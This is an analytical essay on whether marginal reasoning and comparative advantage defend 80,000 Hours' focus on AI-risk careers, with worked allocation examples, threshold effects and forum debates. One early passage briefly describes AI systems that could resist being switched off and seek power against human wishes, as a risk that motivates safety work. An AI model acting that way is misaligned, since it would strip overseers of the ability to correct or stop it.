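# Marginal reasoning and comparative advantage as defences of AI-focused career advice

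## The advice to work on AI risk and the two replies in its defence

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and working time. It took shape in Oxford around 2010. Some members give a tenth or more of their income to charities that do a lot of good per dollar. Many also choose their jobs by how much good those jobs will do. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit founded by Benjamin Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill, is a leading source of advice on that choice. Its name refers to the number of hours in a career, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Todd traced the organisation back to a talk he helped give as a student to about 24 people, six of whom eventually changed their plans completely. Penguin Random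 House, the publisher of Todd's *80,000 Hours*, says the organisation now has over fifty staff and four million readers a year. The staff run a website, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one advising, and their audience extends well beyond the movement.

Today they mostly tell that audience to consider working on AI risk, meaning the chance that advanced AI leads to a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. In its May strategy statement, 80,000 Hours (2026) says the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin" are AI systems that seek power against human wishes, extreme concentration of power among the people who control AI, and biological threats that AI makes easier to create.

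The worry about control arises because engineers cannot write a goal directly into a modern AI system and can only reward behaviour that looks right. A system that learns to pursue long-range goals has a reason to avoid being switched off, almost whatever those goals are. 80,000 Hours gives this worry so much weight because it cares about future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct. But the numbers are large even without them. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd estimates that taking one per cent off the chance of a disaster that could kill everyone is worth about 80 million lives, which is one per cent of the people now alive.

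### How the ranking works

The advice rests on a ranking of problems. *Want to do good?*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' career guide, judges each problem by its scale (how much harm it does, now and in the long run), its neglectedness (how few people and how little money already go to it) and its solvability (how much progress more effort would bring). As a warning about solvability, it cites Scared Straight, an American programme that took young offenders to see the inside of a prison. Participants later committed more crimes than similar young people who did not take part.

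In the more technical version the factors multiply. 80,000 Hours defines solvability as the percentage of a problem that people would solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. Neglectedness supplies the rest, because one more person is a sizeable fraction of a doubling where few people work and a tiny fraction where many do. Counting only people and leaving money aside, this comes to roughly:

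good done by one more person ≈ size of the problem × share solved by doubling the workforce ÷ number of people already there

Suppose 1,000 people work on a problem, and another 1,000 would solve a tenth of it. Each newcomer would then solve 0.01% of the problem on average. If 100,000 people already worked on it, and doubling that number would still solve a tenth, each newcomer would solve a hundredth as much. The problem would have to be a hundred times bigger to make up for that.

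Because of that division by headcount, the ranking applies to newcomers. A problem can drop in the ranking just because more people have started working on it, even if it is as serious as before. Todd accepts that this applies to AI. Now that prominent scientists worry about AI risk, he asks whether some odder issue is today where AI safety was in 2015.

Headcount matters so much because of diminishing returns, the tendency of each further person in a field to add less than the one before. Todd's favourite example is medicine, which he went through with the economist Russ Roberts on EconTalk (2026). Plot the number of doctors in a population against its ill health, and the first few doctors make an enormous difference. Then the curve flattens, and practically all rich countries sit on the flat part. (In a footnote to the career guide the staff allow that returns can also increase, especially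 inside organisations. They still expect diminishing returns to be the norm.)

Another reason for a would-be doctor to reconsider is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. Medical schools have a fixed number of places, so an applicant who turns one down leaves it to somebody else, who would have carried out the most vital operations anyway. By accepting, the first applicant adds only the extra good that comes from being a somewhat better doctor than the replacement. Todd also allows for the share of the credit that belongs to nurses, hospitals and equipment, and estimates that a doctor in Britain saves about one additional life for every ten years of work. He regards the figure as uncertain to within an order of magnitude, and he still thinks medicine does more good than most jobs.

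Neither idea accounts for personal fit, which is how productive someone would be in a job compared with the people who usually take it. Todd's book gives the example of Fred Mulder, an Oxford student who considered social work but concluded he would be terrible at it. Mulder then came across a chest of Picasso prints in Paris, bought them with his graduate stipend, sold them at a profit and became an art dealer. His donations, and those of a giving circle he set up, have paid for tens of people to take charity jobs they could not otherwise have had. 80,000 Hours considers fit important enough to overturn its own ranking. According to the career guide, a person can easily do better in a less pressing area that suits them well.

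### The advice from 2016 to late 2026

AI risk has headed the list since 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and Todd wrote a short piece urging people to work on AI risk. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that the 2016 analysis rated AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, the lowest-rated area. Todd now estimates that work on AI risk is "plausibly" 100 times more impactful than work on the best global health programmes, partly because AI risk receives under 1% as much investment. He did not follow his own advice then because he thought that building the effective altruism movement suited his skills better. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026 that he almost wishes he had followed it.

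For nine years after the top ranking, 80,000 Hours still covered a variety of topics on its podcast and wrote about careers in other fields. In March 2025, its *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* announced a change. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as a human can, and the staff now thought it plausible that companies would build it by 2030. They would therefore put their proactive effort into helping people make the transition to AGI go well, and do "little to no investigation" of promising careers unrelated to AI. Existing articles on other subjects would stay online, perhaps less prominently, but readers should not expect new ones. The job board would still list other roles but raise its bar for them.

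The staff said they made so clean a break because they did not have enough writers and researchers to cover AI safety well and other things too. They chose what to cover by how much it helps AI go better, so they still partly covered pandemics, for instance. They acknowledged that the areas they were leaving "will be more neglected". They also wrote that most of the very best ways to do good with a career now involve AGI, but that they "still don't think that everyone trying to maximise the impact" of a career should be working on AI. In June 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) broadened the top entry. Until then, the organisation's main article on AI risk had mostly concerned systems whose goals conflict with human interests.

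Todd's book, rewritten ten years after its first edition, came out in the United States on 26 May 2026. Its top three problems are nearly tied: losing control of AI, AI-enabled concentration of power, and pandemics. Great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change follow. Todd relies heavily on neglectedness. He estimates that about 1,000 people research how to keep AI aligned with human intentions or under human control, and that only tens work directly on concentration of power, so a reader who switched now could be among the first 10,000 people working on these risks. But he repeats the limit from 2025 that even readers who agree with the whole list should not all pick the first item. He writes that an amazing opportunity on a second-tier problem beats a mediocre one at the top.

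Todd's first answer to people who doubt that they suit an AI job is that their idea of one may be too narrow. Organisations in the field tell 80,000 Hours that they are short of people for operations work, such as management, hiring and accounting. Todd adds communications and government policy, and thinks newcomers can often get into such work within a couple of months. This answer extends the advice to more people.

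The job board narrowed further in July 2026, when its manager announced in 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that it would stop listing mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change. AI progress during the year had convinced him that this was becoming an "all-hands-on-deck situation". The board will keep listing junior roles in those fields, largely because they teach skills that people might later bring to AI. He answered the objection that some people's best opportunities lie elsewhere by arguing that people are usually suited to a type of role rather than a cause, since every field needs operations and communications people. Personal fit therefore matters less here than in the 2025 post, where it was a reason for some people not to work on AI at all. He did grant that any bar will exclude some people's best options.

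It is unclear how much the change will alter behaviour, because most of the board's users already clicked mainly on one kind of role. Since the 2025 shift, about 88% had clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to AI, 8% only or mostly on other roles, and 4% on a balance of the two. The manager wrote that he could be wrong, and he linked more prominently to three other job boards that carry the kinds of role he was dropping.

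The ranking still includes other causes. As of September 2026, the site menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* lists factory farming, global health and climate change among the organisation's core problems. The staff also don't expect everyone to switch to AI risk. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, a November article in the organisation's newsletter, Wiblin (2026) calls it "fantastic" if a reader can switch full time, but says that most people can't and suggests projects for them.

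### The objection and the replies

Critics object that advice like this steers too many people into one field. They say that newcomers who want to do good and might have gone into global health or nuclear security keep hearing the same recommendation, while 80,000 Hours has largely stopped looking for openings in those fields. One reader made roughly this complaint when commenting on the organisation's March 2025 announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, adding that if transformative AI were five years away, the world would need nuclear and pandemic specialists more than ever.

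Defenders have a marginal reply and a comparative-advantage reply.

The marginal reply is that career advice is meant to guide the next person, given where everyone already works, not to divide up the whole workforce. AI risk comes first while only a few thousand people work on it, but if enough people joined them, the same reasoning would favour a different field for the next person. The forum post *If EA ruled the world* argues that a movement that controlled all the world's resources would already have filled its most urgent jobs and would then need people to deliver the mail.

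According to the comparative-advantage reply, advice that favours AI does not leave other fields without people, because people choose problems by relative suitability. In economics, a person's comparative advantage is the activity for which they give up the least other output. On this view, people who suit AI work will take the advice, and those who would have to give up more valuable work elsewhere will stay where they are.

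The marginal reply is about how many people a field still needs, and the comparative-advantage reply is about which people should go into it, so either could be right even if the other is wrong. The two are easy to conflate, as a commenter under the postal-service post does in a few lines.

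## Marginal, average and total value

The marginal reply depends on separating three quantities that people often run together when they talk about how much good a job does. If x people work in a field, its total value, V(x), is the good they all do together. The other two follow from it:

average value = V(x) ÷ x

marginal value = V(x + 1) − V(x)

The average value is the total divided by the number of people in the field. The marginal value is what one more person would add, which in a large field is nearly equal to the slope of V at x.

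In medicine, average and marginal value differ by a factor of ten. 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save?* first divides the part of Britain's good health that medicine accounts for by the number of doctors, which gives an average of about 70 lives saved per doctor over a career. It then estimates the marginal value from a curve that relates ill health to the number of doctors and flattens as that number rises. At Britain's level of 300 doctors per 100,000 people, the curve gives 26,678 years of healthy life lost each year. Adding a 301st doctor reduces this to 26,673. Saving five years annually over a 40-year career adds up to 200 healthy years, or about seven lives at the article's rate of 30 healthy years per life. Further deductions bring the estimate down to one or two lives.

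A large total value can also be a misleading guide to marginal value. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, but governments and the Gates Foundation are already pursuing it vigorously. In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, 80,000 Hours therefore considers it less likely to be a top opportunity for a new donor.

### Dividing a thousand people

Imagine a group of 1,000 people who want to do as much good as they can between them. Some number x of them work on AI and the remaining y do other work. In some common unit of good, the two fields produce:

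AI: 3√x

other work: √y

Both fields have diminishing returns, and AI work does three times as much good as other work when each has the same number of people. The figures are invented to illustrate the argument.

| People in AI / elsewhere | Total value | Next person would add in AI | Next person would add elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / 500 | 89.4 | 0.067 | 0.022 |
| 800 / 200 | 99.0 | 0.053 | 0.035 |
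| 900 / 100 | 100.0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 950 / 50 | 99.5 | 0.049 | 0.070 |
| 1,000 / 0 | 94.9 | 0.047 | 1.000 |

The best split is 900 to 100. The economist Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, gives the general reason. Whenever a unit of resources yields less in one use than it would in another, moving it raises the total. So an allocation can only be the best one if no such move remains, which means that the last person in each field adds the same amount. (A field can also be empty at the best allocation, if even its first worker would add less than the last worker elsewhere.) In the example, setting the two slopes equal gives:

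3 ÷ (2√x) = 1 ÷ (2√y), so √x = 3√y, and x = 9y

With 1,000 people to divide, that means 900 in AI and 100 elsewhere.

This equal-margins rule concerns only the last person in each field. At the best split, AI produces 90 units and the hundred people working on everything else produce 10. Those hundred are still more useful where they are, because if they all moved to AI, they would add only 4.9 units there and the group would lose the 10.

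Getting the split slightly wrong makes little difference. With 50 people too many in AI, the group still does 99.5 units of good. Even sending everyone to AI reduces the total by only about 5%, less than an even split would. That loss is small because AI has a threefold advantage in the example. If the two fields were equally productive, putting everybody into AI would yield 31.6 units, compared with 44.7 for an even split. So the loss from sending too many people to one field depends heavily on how much better that field is, which can't be calculated from a formula.

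### What a claim about the margin leaves open

When 500 people work in AI and 500 work elsewhere, the next person adds three times as much value in AI, so an adviser is right to recommend AI. Once enough people have moved into AI to make the split 950 to 50, the next person adds about 45% more value elsewhere, and the same advice is wrong.

In the example, "AI is best at the margin" is true whenever fewer than 900 people work in AI, whether the number is 100 or 899. Someone who hears it learns that more people should move into AI, but not how many.

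How far the current split is from the best one also depends on how quickly returns diminish, not just on how much better AI is at the margin. 80,000 Hours thinks returns to work on a problem most likely diminish logarithmically, which means each doubling of the workforce adds the same amount. If the two fields produced 3 ln x and ln y instead of 3√x and √y, the next person at 500/500 would still add three times as much in AI, but the best split would be 750 to 250 instead of 900 to 100. Two advisers could therefore agree about where the next person should go and still disagree about where 150 people should work.

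When 80,000 Hours ranks problems, it divides by headcount, which assumes that returns are logarithmic. The forum post *Concave and convex altruism* shows that if the fraction of a problem solved is proportional to ln(inputs), the slope of total value is proportional to 1 ÷ inputs. The post warns that this result is simple because someone chose the curve to make it so. Another forum post, *Against neglectedness*, objects that the framework is insensitive to how steeply returns diminish, although that steepness is what makes neglectedness matter. A shortage of people is good evidence that more should join, but predicting when the shortage will end requires knowing the rest of the curve.

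In a footnote to its figures about doctors, 80,000 Hours says its reasoning assumes that the rest of the world stays as it is. If everyone in Britain who wanted to be a doctor read the articles and chose something else, an additional doctor could eventually do a lot more good.

Changing fields also loses some value, because people have to retrain and give up what they have built. Pigou worked out that a move is therefore worth making only if the difference in marginal value between the two fields exceeds this loss. Suppose that each switch loses the group 0.01 units. Starting from 500/500, people should move into AI only until about 854 work there. Starting from 950/50, they should leave AI only until about 928 remain. Anywhere between those numbers, nobody should switch, even though 900 would be best if switching involved no loss. Where a group should end up therefore depends partly on where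 it began. Students have less to give up than people in mid-career, so it makes sense for them to do more of the switching.

### Benefits that come in steps

All of this assumes diminishing returns. The usual reason for expecting them is that people take the best opportunities first. The only exception 80,000 Hours allows within a problem is at very small scales, and it isn't sure even of that, because early work on an untouched problem also reveals how promising the problem is.

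The philosophers Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, think that the exceptions are larger and more important. They criticise how charity evaluators estimate what the next donation will do. An evaluator divides a programme's past benefits by its past costs or, with better data, the latest change in benefits by the latest change in costs, and then predicts that the next dollar will do about as much good as the last. Côté and Steuwer call this "myopic marginalism" and argue that it works only where benefits rise smoothly with the size of a programme.

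One example is a farmer whose field is full of rocks that each take two people to lift. The first worker moves nothing and adding a second gets a whole rock moved, though neither is the better worker. If the farmer judged the value of the next worker by what the first achieved, the farmer would never hire anyone.

Their main real-world example is female genital mutilation. In communities where men refuse to marry women who have not undergone it, a mother who alone refuses leaves her daughter healthier but with little prospect of marriage. So the first few refusals can make people worse off. But each refusal also weakens the penalty for the next family, and once some number of families, n, have refused, everyone is better off stopping. Persuading the nth family then brings all the benefits of ending the practice, while persuading each earlier family seemed to do no good or even harm. Chinese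 footbinding lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. An evaluator who inspected a campaign against such a practice just before the tipping point would find years of spending and no success.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, divides the credit fairly in such cases. It averages what each person adds over all the orders in which the people could have arrived, so each of the two workers gets half a lump. But calculating it requires knowing how many people the task takes. Planners sometimes know this kind of threshold. For example, a water treatment plant is useless until investors have covered its fixed costs, which engineers can estimate, and after that each day of running it brings roughly the same benefit. Nobody knows this number in advance for a social norm, and Côté and Steuwer doubt that past cases are similar enough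 to estimate it from. They conclude that people may reasonably donate either to well-measured charities or to campaigns of this kind.

The value of labour can rise in steps, as can the value of donations to reduce poverty. *Concave and convex altruism* describes ten people choosing among the same ten projects, each of which achieves little until several people have joined. They don't mind which project they choose, as long as they all choose the same one.

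This makes a small headcount ambiguous for career advice. It may mean that the best opportunities are still open, as the ranking of problems assumes, or that the field has too few people to get anything done. Advisers can't tell which from the record of the people already there, because a field just short of the number of people it needs to make progress looks the same as one that won't make any.

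The marginal rule can then do badly. Suppose we change the invented example so that other work achieves nothing until 400 people are doing it, and is then worth 60 units. With 900 people in AI and 100 elsewhere, the next person adds 0.05 units in AI and nothing elsewhere. If people follow the marginal rule, everyone ends up in AI and does 94.9 units of good, while a 600/400 split would do 133.5. But no single person can raise the total by leaving AI, and if only 399 people left, it would fall to about 73.5 units.

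Pigou recognised this difficulty. He wrote that when returns can increase, an allocation with equal margins may be only the top of one hill among several, higher than everything around it but lower than the highest hill. He added that a point near the summit of the highest hill may be higher than every other summit. In the example, a group that overshot and sent 450 people to other work would still do 130.4 units of good, far more than it could do by following the marginal rule.

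Threshold effects could support either side in the dispute about AI. If other fields need a minimum number of specialists, critics are right to worry about losing people from them. But AI work may have a threshold too. For example, if governments will only agree on limits to dangerous AI once a large body of experts can design and check them, the case for concentrating people in AI work gets stronger as more join.

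### Broi on low-hanging fruit

Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, is more concerned with what effective altruists look for than with measurement. Broi defines "systemic interventions" as those whose marginal returns increase over some large range of resources, often because an institution is hard to change until enough people push at once. The movement's researchers commonly assume diminishing returns instead, and Broi quotes 80,000 Hours applying that assumption to careers. The resulting advice is to take the easiest gains first and move on to the next best option when those run out. A popular metaphor in the movement compares this to prospectors picking up loose gold nuggets. Broi replies that there may be a large seam deep underground, and that it might be better to start digging for it instead of collecting nuggets.

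In a simple example, Alice and Bob each choose between an ordinary project and a systemic one. The ordinary project does 0.6 units of good with one person and 1 unit with two, so the second person adds only 0.4. The systemic project does nothing with one person and 2 units with two. If both are on the ordinary project and Alice alone switches, the total falls from 1 to 0.6, so by marginal reasoning she should stay, and so should Bob. Together they then do 1 unit of good, although they would do 2 if they both switched.

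Broi blames the working assumptions for this and rejects an earlier argument by the philosopher Dietz that effective altruism's basic principle is at fault. Alice and Bob could talk to each other and agree to switch. They fail to do so because they expect diminishing returns and therefore never consider what two people could do that one could not.

Where returns diminish, someone choosing a career has no reason to wait and can start on the best remaining job today. People hardly need to consult one another in this case, beyond making sure that they don't all take the same job. But if a project needs a critical mass, people have to commit to it together, and it may be better to spend some years building skills and join when enough others are ready.

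Broi also points out that small successes can make the large one harder to achieve. If a charity provides a service that the state provides badly, the people who would have pressed the state to improve may turn to the charity instead. Similarly, a profession's most capable people could keep accepting useful small jobs and leave a big project unstaffed.

Broi acknowledges that this is incomplete as an objection to actual advice. The paper does not show that any particular systemic intervention is the best option available, or that assuming diminishing returns has led researchers to miss one. Broi also concedes that a step in actual returns need not produce a step in expected returns, because people usually don't know where the step is.

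### When nobody knows where the step is

That concession is the basis of the best defence of marginal reasoning. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose again that other work is worth 60 units once enough people do it, but that "enough" is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000. Each additional person then has a one in 1,000 chance of completing the step, and so adds 0.06 units in expectation, whether they come first or five-hundredth. Expected value now rises in a straight line instead of a step, so the equal-margins rule works again. Under that rule, 625 people work in AI and 375 elsewhere, for an expected total of 97.5 units. The group will actually get either 75 units or 135, but no other split has a higher expected total.

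80,000 Hours scores problems by expected value, giving a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same score as a certain 10% reduction. Expected returns can diminish even when the outcome is all or nothing, as in an election. Each extra donation to a well-funded political campaign probably raises its chance of winning by less than the one before.

Philosophers have tested the argument most thoroughly on the ethics of buying meat. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) considers a butcher who orders chickens in batches. Most purchases change nothing, but if every hundredth one triggers an order for a hundred more, each customer has a one in 100 chance of causing a hundred chickens to be raised, or one chicken per purchase in expectation. The customer does not need to know the batch size, because a larger batch makes the chance smaller and the effect larger in proportion.

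Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that the chance of crossing a threshold and the effect of crossing it need not balance. Budolfson's example is a man who prints 20,000 T-shirts a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and will print more only if sales pass 18,000. Anyone who knows these facts knows that one more purchase has almost no chance of pushing sales past 18,000, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is far below the average effect of purchases.

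In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden defends Kagan's conclusion for most realistic cases. Hedden argues that slack in a supply chain only moves the steps, and a shopper who knows that slack exists still doesn't know where the steps are. But Hedden accepts that the conclusion isn't guaranteed to hold. As people learn more about where the steps are and what others will do, the expected effect of one more act usually falls, though it rises if they are right at a step.

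In *Counting Your Chickens*, Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) give more exact conditions for the smoothing to work. They estimate that if Americans bought a million more chickens in a week, farms would raise about 760,000 more. That total is the sum of what each successive purchase adds, so the average purchase adds about 0.76 of a chicken. If there is no reason to think a particular purchase adds more or less than the others, its expected effect is roughly that average.

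Someone choosing a career often does know something that distinguishes them from the others. The first person to enter an empty field, for example, can be fairly sure that it needs more than one. Suppose the group knows that other work needs between 351 and 450 people to produce a benefit, with each number equally likely. In expectation, the first 350 people then add nothing, and each of the next hundred adds 0.6. Uncertainty about the threshold makes the step more gradual but does not remove it, which gives the shape that *Concave and convex altruism* describes as an S-curve. If 900 people start in AI and 100 in other work, marginal reasoning still leads everyone into AI, though 550 in AI and 450 in other work would be far better.

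Côté and Steuwer would also question the probabilities. If we know only that n lies somewhere between one and everybody, they think we know too little to base an estimate on, and treating every number as equally likely produces a figure without adding any knowledge. They think it is reasonable, but not obligatory, for people who dislike bets with unknown odds to prefer work with well-measured results. They add that if everyone in a movement chooses this way, the movement will always pass over the kinds of good that are hard to measure.

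How much the steps matter also depends on who is choosing. One person deciding between a field of 900 people and a field of 100 usually does best to compare what they would add to each. An organisation that can direct 350 people at once has to compare whole allocations, because those people could together reach a step that none of them could reach alone.

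## Whether critics confuse the next person with everyone

Defenders who give the marginal reply think that critics have made a specific mistake, which is to hear advice to one person as a plan for everybody. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Career advice addresses one person, who is choosing one career.
2. That person cannot change where everyone else works.
3. Given where everyone else works now, the person would do the most good in AI.
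4. So an adviser should recommend AI to that person.
5. Nothing follows about how many people should ideally work on AI.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, a claim about the world at a particular time. Whether that premise is true is a separate question from whether AI is the most important problem. A participant in the 2025 debate described someone who thinks climate change is the biggest problem facing humanity but still wouldn't send the next graduate into that field. The field might need money more than people, or might already attract all the excellent candidates it can employ.

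Step 5 is slightly too strong. When returns diminish smoothly, premise 3 does imply that more people should move into AI, though not how many. So a critic who says that too many people work on AI is contradicting the adviser, and may not be confused.

### Career advice in a world run on these priorities

Effective altruists rank problems on the understanding that each person controls one career, or at most has some influence over a few thousand people and some millions or billions of dollars. *If EA ruled the world* uses a thought experiment to address people who take the ranking as absolute. These people tend to assume either that effective altruists want everyone to work on AI safety, or that they want nobody to work on problems just below the top of the list.

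Suppose instead that a world government with their priorities ran its own version of 80,000 Hours. Once the jobs in AI safety were filled, its advisers would tell some people to work on serious problems that don't make today's list, and others to become postal workers, even though the mail would be no more important than it is now.

By the equal-margins rule, one more postal worker and one more AI researcher would add the same amount of good in a perfectly run world, so the advisers would have no reason to prefer either job for someone equally suited to both. But they would care a great deal if all the postal workers had left to study AI. One commenter similarly argued that if the people who supply food, water and transport became as few as those now in typical effective altruist jobs, recruiters would look only for farmers and bus drivers.

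Another commenter objected that this described a command economy, and that such economies have a terrible record. The author agreed and reworded the example to leave open how the world allocates people to jobs. Someone else suggested that wages could allocate them. If pay tracked the value each job adds to the world, wages would show when one more safety researcher was worth no more than one more postal worker.

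The objection matters because the imaginary advisers need a way to know when to change their advice. They can either look at the whole allocation of people to jobs or infer this from wages. Real wages don't track value to the world, which is much of why anyone consults 80,000 Hours, so real advisers have to estimate for themselves when their advice should change.

The thought experiment shows that someone can put AI first today without wanting the mail to stop, but not how close the real world is to the point where the advice should change. Other people already deliver the mail, so a movement of a few thousand could send every member into AI without delaying it. The marginal reply is therefore compatible with very lopsided advice, which is reasonable as long as the rest of the world staffs the other fields. The reply is less reassuring about a field that gets many of its workers from the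 movement.

### What the critics wrote

Much of the argument took place in two discussions on the Effective Altruism Forum. One was in 2019. The other followed the March 2025 announcement, under the title *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. Critics made four claims that are easy to run together:

- Advisers are telling everyone to work on AI.
- The movement already has too large a share of its people in AI.
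- The margin has moved, so advice that used to be right no longer is.
- An organisation like 80,000 Hours should not advise on one problem only.

The marginal reply is a good answer to the claim about "everyone". It does much less against the others.

The 2019 critic read the main advice article on 80,000 Hours' home page and concluded that the organisation now wanted effective altruism to focus only on AI. The article set aside climate change and nuclear war as less neglected, and covered global poverty and animal welfare in one sentence. The critic thought AI safety was a respectable field that should keep its funding, but questioned recommending it to everyone, arguing that over 99.9% of the population could not do productive research in it.

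Todd replied that the article recommended no such thing. Only two of its nine priority career paths were directly about AI safety, and it said there were many good options it didn't list. It also discussed personal fit and coordination with other people, either of which could make a lower-ranked problem the better choice. A colleague added that the staff did not think the movement should focus anywhere near that narrowly. Another commenter quoted an 80,000 Hours passage saying that a large group working together should probably spread out over several problems.

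This answers the charge that 80,000 Hours was telling everyone to work on AI, but it differs from the marginal reply. On the marginal reply, all nine paths could be in AI without implying that everyone should take one. Todd pointed instead to the variety of the recommendations, which works only while they stay varied. The critic was only partly satisfied, because many of the other seven paths could be ways of helping AI safety indirectly. Todd's colleague partly agreed, saying that most of the other paths were about building the movement's capacity, so the page could give the impression that AI dominated. The colleague expected AI to make up a smaller part of the organisation's content over the next few years.

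The critic also argued that advanced AI might be decades away, that nobody knew which safety research was useful, and that leading researchers expected AI to turn out safe without the movement's help. The argument about timing looks weak now, but all three are objections to premise 3, and explaining what "marginal" means doesn't answer them. One of the researchers the critic cited rightly responded by discussing the size of the risk. The researcher argued that a 90% chance of things going well still leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe, which is worth reducing, but added that the 10% figure was not at all robust.

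### Whether too many people already work on AI

One participant in the 2025 thread was glad that 80,000 Hours was taking AI progress seriously, but warned that people in the movement's other fields were already dissatisfied with how much attention, talent and money went to AI safety, and would now be even more dissatisfied.

The large share of people working on AI is poor evidence that the share is too large. In the invented example of 1,000 people, the best split put 900 of them in AI. A critic who infers that too many people work on AI from the fact that most do assumes that a good allocation is fairly even, and defenders are right to object. But if the critic says that the next person would do more good in pandemic prevention, the two sides disagree about premise 3 and have to compare what people in each field are doing and what they lack.

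The philosopher Richard Chappell suggests a question that helps to tell these critics apart. *Marginal Persuasion* (2025), a defence of effective altruism in general and not of its advice about AI, asks whether the world would be better if people were slightly more or less impartial than they are now, and whether they should pay slightly more or less attention to cost-effectiveness. Chappell thinks the answers are obvious, and complains that prominent critics attack the most extreme versions of the movement's ideas without saying which way they would like ordinary people to move.

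For career advice, the marginal question is whether slightly more or slightly fewer readers should go into AI than do now. Only critics who answer "fewer" disagree with the marginal claim, and they need to explain where those people should go instead. Critics who answer "more" may still dislike how 80,000 Hours runs its website. I think this is a fairer test than asking whether critics have understood the word "marginal", because they have to take a position but are not presumed wrong.

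Chappell allows that the answer is not always decisive, because it can be worth "plowing through a local minimum" to reach something better if people are confident enough of getting all the way through. This is the same difficulty as Pigou's several hills. Chappell's question covers only small changes, so the answer cannot show when a large move in the opposite direction would be better still.

The best cause at the margin is not necessarily the best for everyone. Effective altruists can also mislead people in the other direction, by making causes that are not the best at the margin seem worthless. When they talk constantly about the single best cause, they obscure that many people who would not give their next donation to AI safety would still want some of the world's money to go there. A commenter on the forum warned that this puts the movement in a difficult rhetorical position.

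### Whether the margin has moved

Three weeks before the 2025 announcement, Elmore, an advocate of pausing AI development, accused other effective altruists of making the mistake they attribute to critics. In *EAs forgot what “marginal” means*, Elmore (2025) points out that a marginal recommendation is about what a new person should do, given everyone already working on a problem. Elmore often hears “marginal” used to mean the best thing anyone could do at any time.

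The example is the advice to keep quiet about AI safety while rising through government. Elmore thinks this was plausible at the margin six years earlier, though always questionable, but that the public now knows far more about AI safety and there is much less reason for secrecy. People still repeat the advice as though it applied today. Others start from a future they consider inevitable and work out what would be best at the margin in that future. Elmore doesn't object to speculation, but thinks these people are passing off possibilities as facts.

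Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suspected that Elmore simply disagreed with these people about which actions work. Elmore insisted that the complaint was about the word "marginal". Nanda asked whether it would be fine for people to say the same things without that word, and Elmore said yes, because their assumptions would then be visible.

Nanda is partly right, because Elmore also complains that people undervalue the slow work of changing public opinion compared with a slim chance of a technical breakthrough, which is plainly a dispute about expected value. But the complaint about old advice still holds, because Premise 3 contains the word "now", and an adviser who leaves it out is no longer giving the marginal reply.

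Todd treats the margin as changing over time. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026, he said that work on AI becomes less neglected and offers less leverage as time passes, while a young person's ability to help increases. Someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to do 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. Todd suggested that people have the most impact in the year when the falling curve for leverage crosses the rising curve for their ability to help.

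The crossing point is only a rough guide. If impact is ability multiplied by leverage, it peaks when ability is growing at about the same percentage rate as leverage is shrinking. If leverage falls by 20% a year, a student whose ability grows by 50% a year gains by waiting, because 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. An official whose ability grows by 5% a year loses by waiting, because 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84. So two people who both belong in AI may need different advice about whether to wait.

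It is less clear how advisers would notice that AI as a whole had stopped being the best place for the next person. In the March 2025 announcement, 80,000 Hours promised to identify signs that its new strategy was going wrong, such as new information about the likely path of AI or about its own ability to have an impact. One reader wanted a firmer promise that the organisation would return to its broader focus if investment in AI fell below a stated sum or progress stalled by 2030. Neither set of examples includes the number of people working on AI risk. Yet premise 3 could become false just because enough people had taken the advice, even if AI kept advancing at full speed.

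### Whether one organisation should advise on one problem

Several of the critics in the 2025 thread clearly understood marginal reasoning and accepted its conclusion about AI. One, posting as zdgroff, worked on AI full time and thought it probably the most pressing problem, but was unsure enough to want the movement's central organisations to remain broad. In a survey, about 30% of effective altruists had said that they would not have got involved without the movement's focus on their own top cause, so a narrower 80,000 Hours would lose some of its audience. Ben Plaut, an AI safety researcher, contrasted helping people do the most good as they see it with helping them do the most good as the adviser sees it. Plaut accepted that the adviser's view might be the better guide in this case, but thought the change could weaken the movement as a community that treats doing good as an open question.

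A broad adviser might even recruit more people to AI than a narrow one. Romain Barbe, who translated 80,000 Hours' career guide into French, had found effective altruism while looking for general advice about doing good, and would have skipped a website about AI. Barbe later came to regard existential risk as a top priority and gave the largest part of the previous year's donations to AI. This is one person's story, but it suggests that narrowing the advice could work against its own aim. Arden Koehler, who leads the organisation's web programme, agreed that the audience might shrink but hoped to attract other people instead, such as older readers who respond more to urgency.

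Cody Fenwick, also of 80,000 Hours, told a critic that it was incredibly valuable for others to keep working to reduce present suffering. Fenwick wrote that the change "just means 80k thinks our next marginal efforts are best focused" on the risks from AI.

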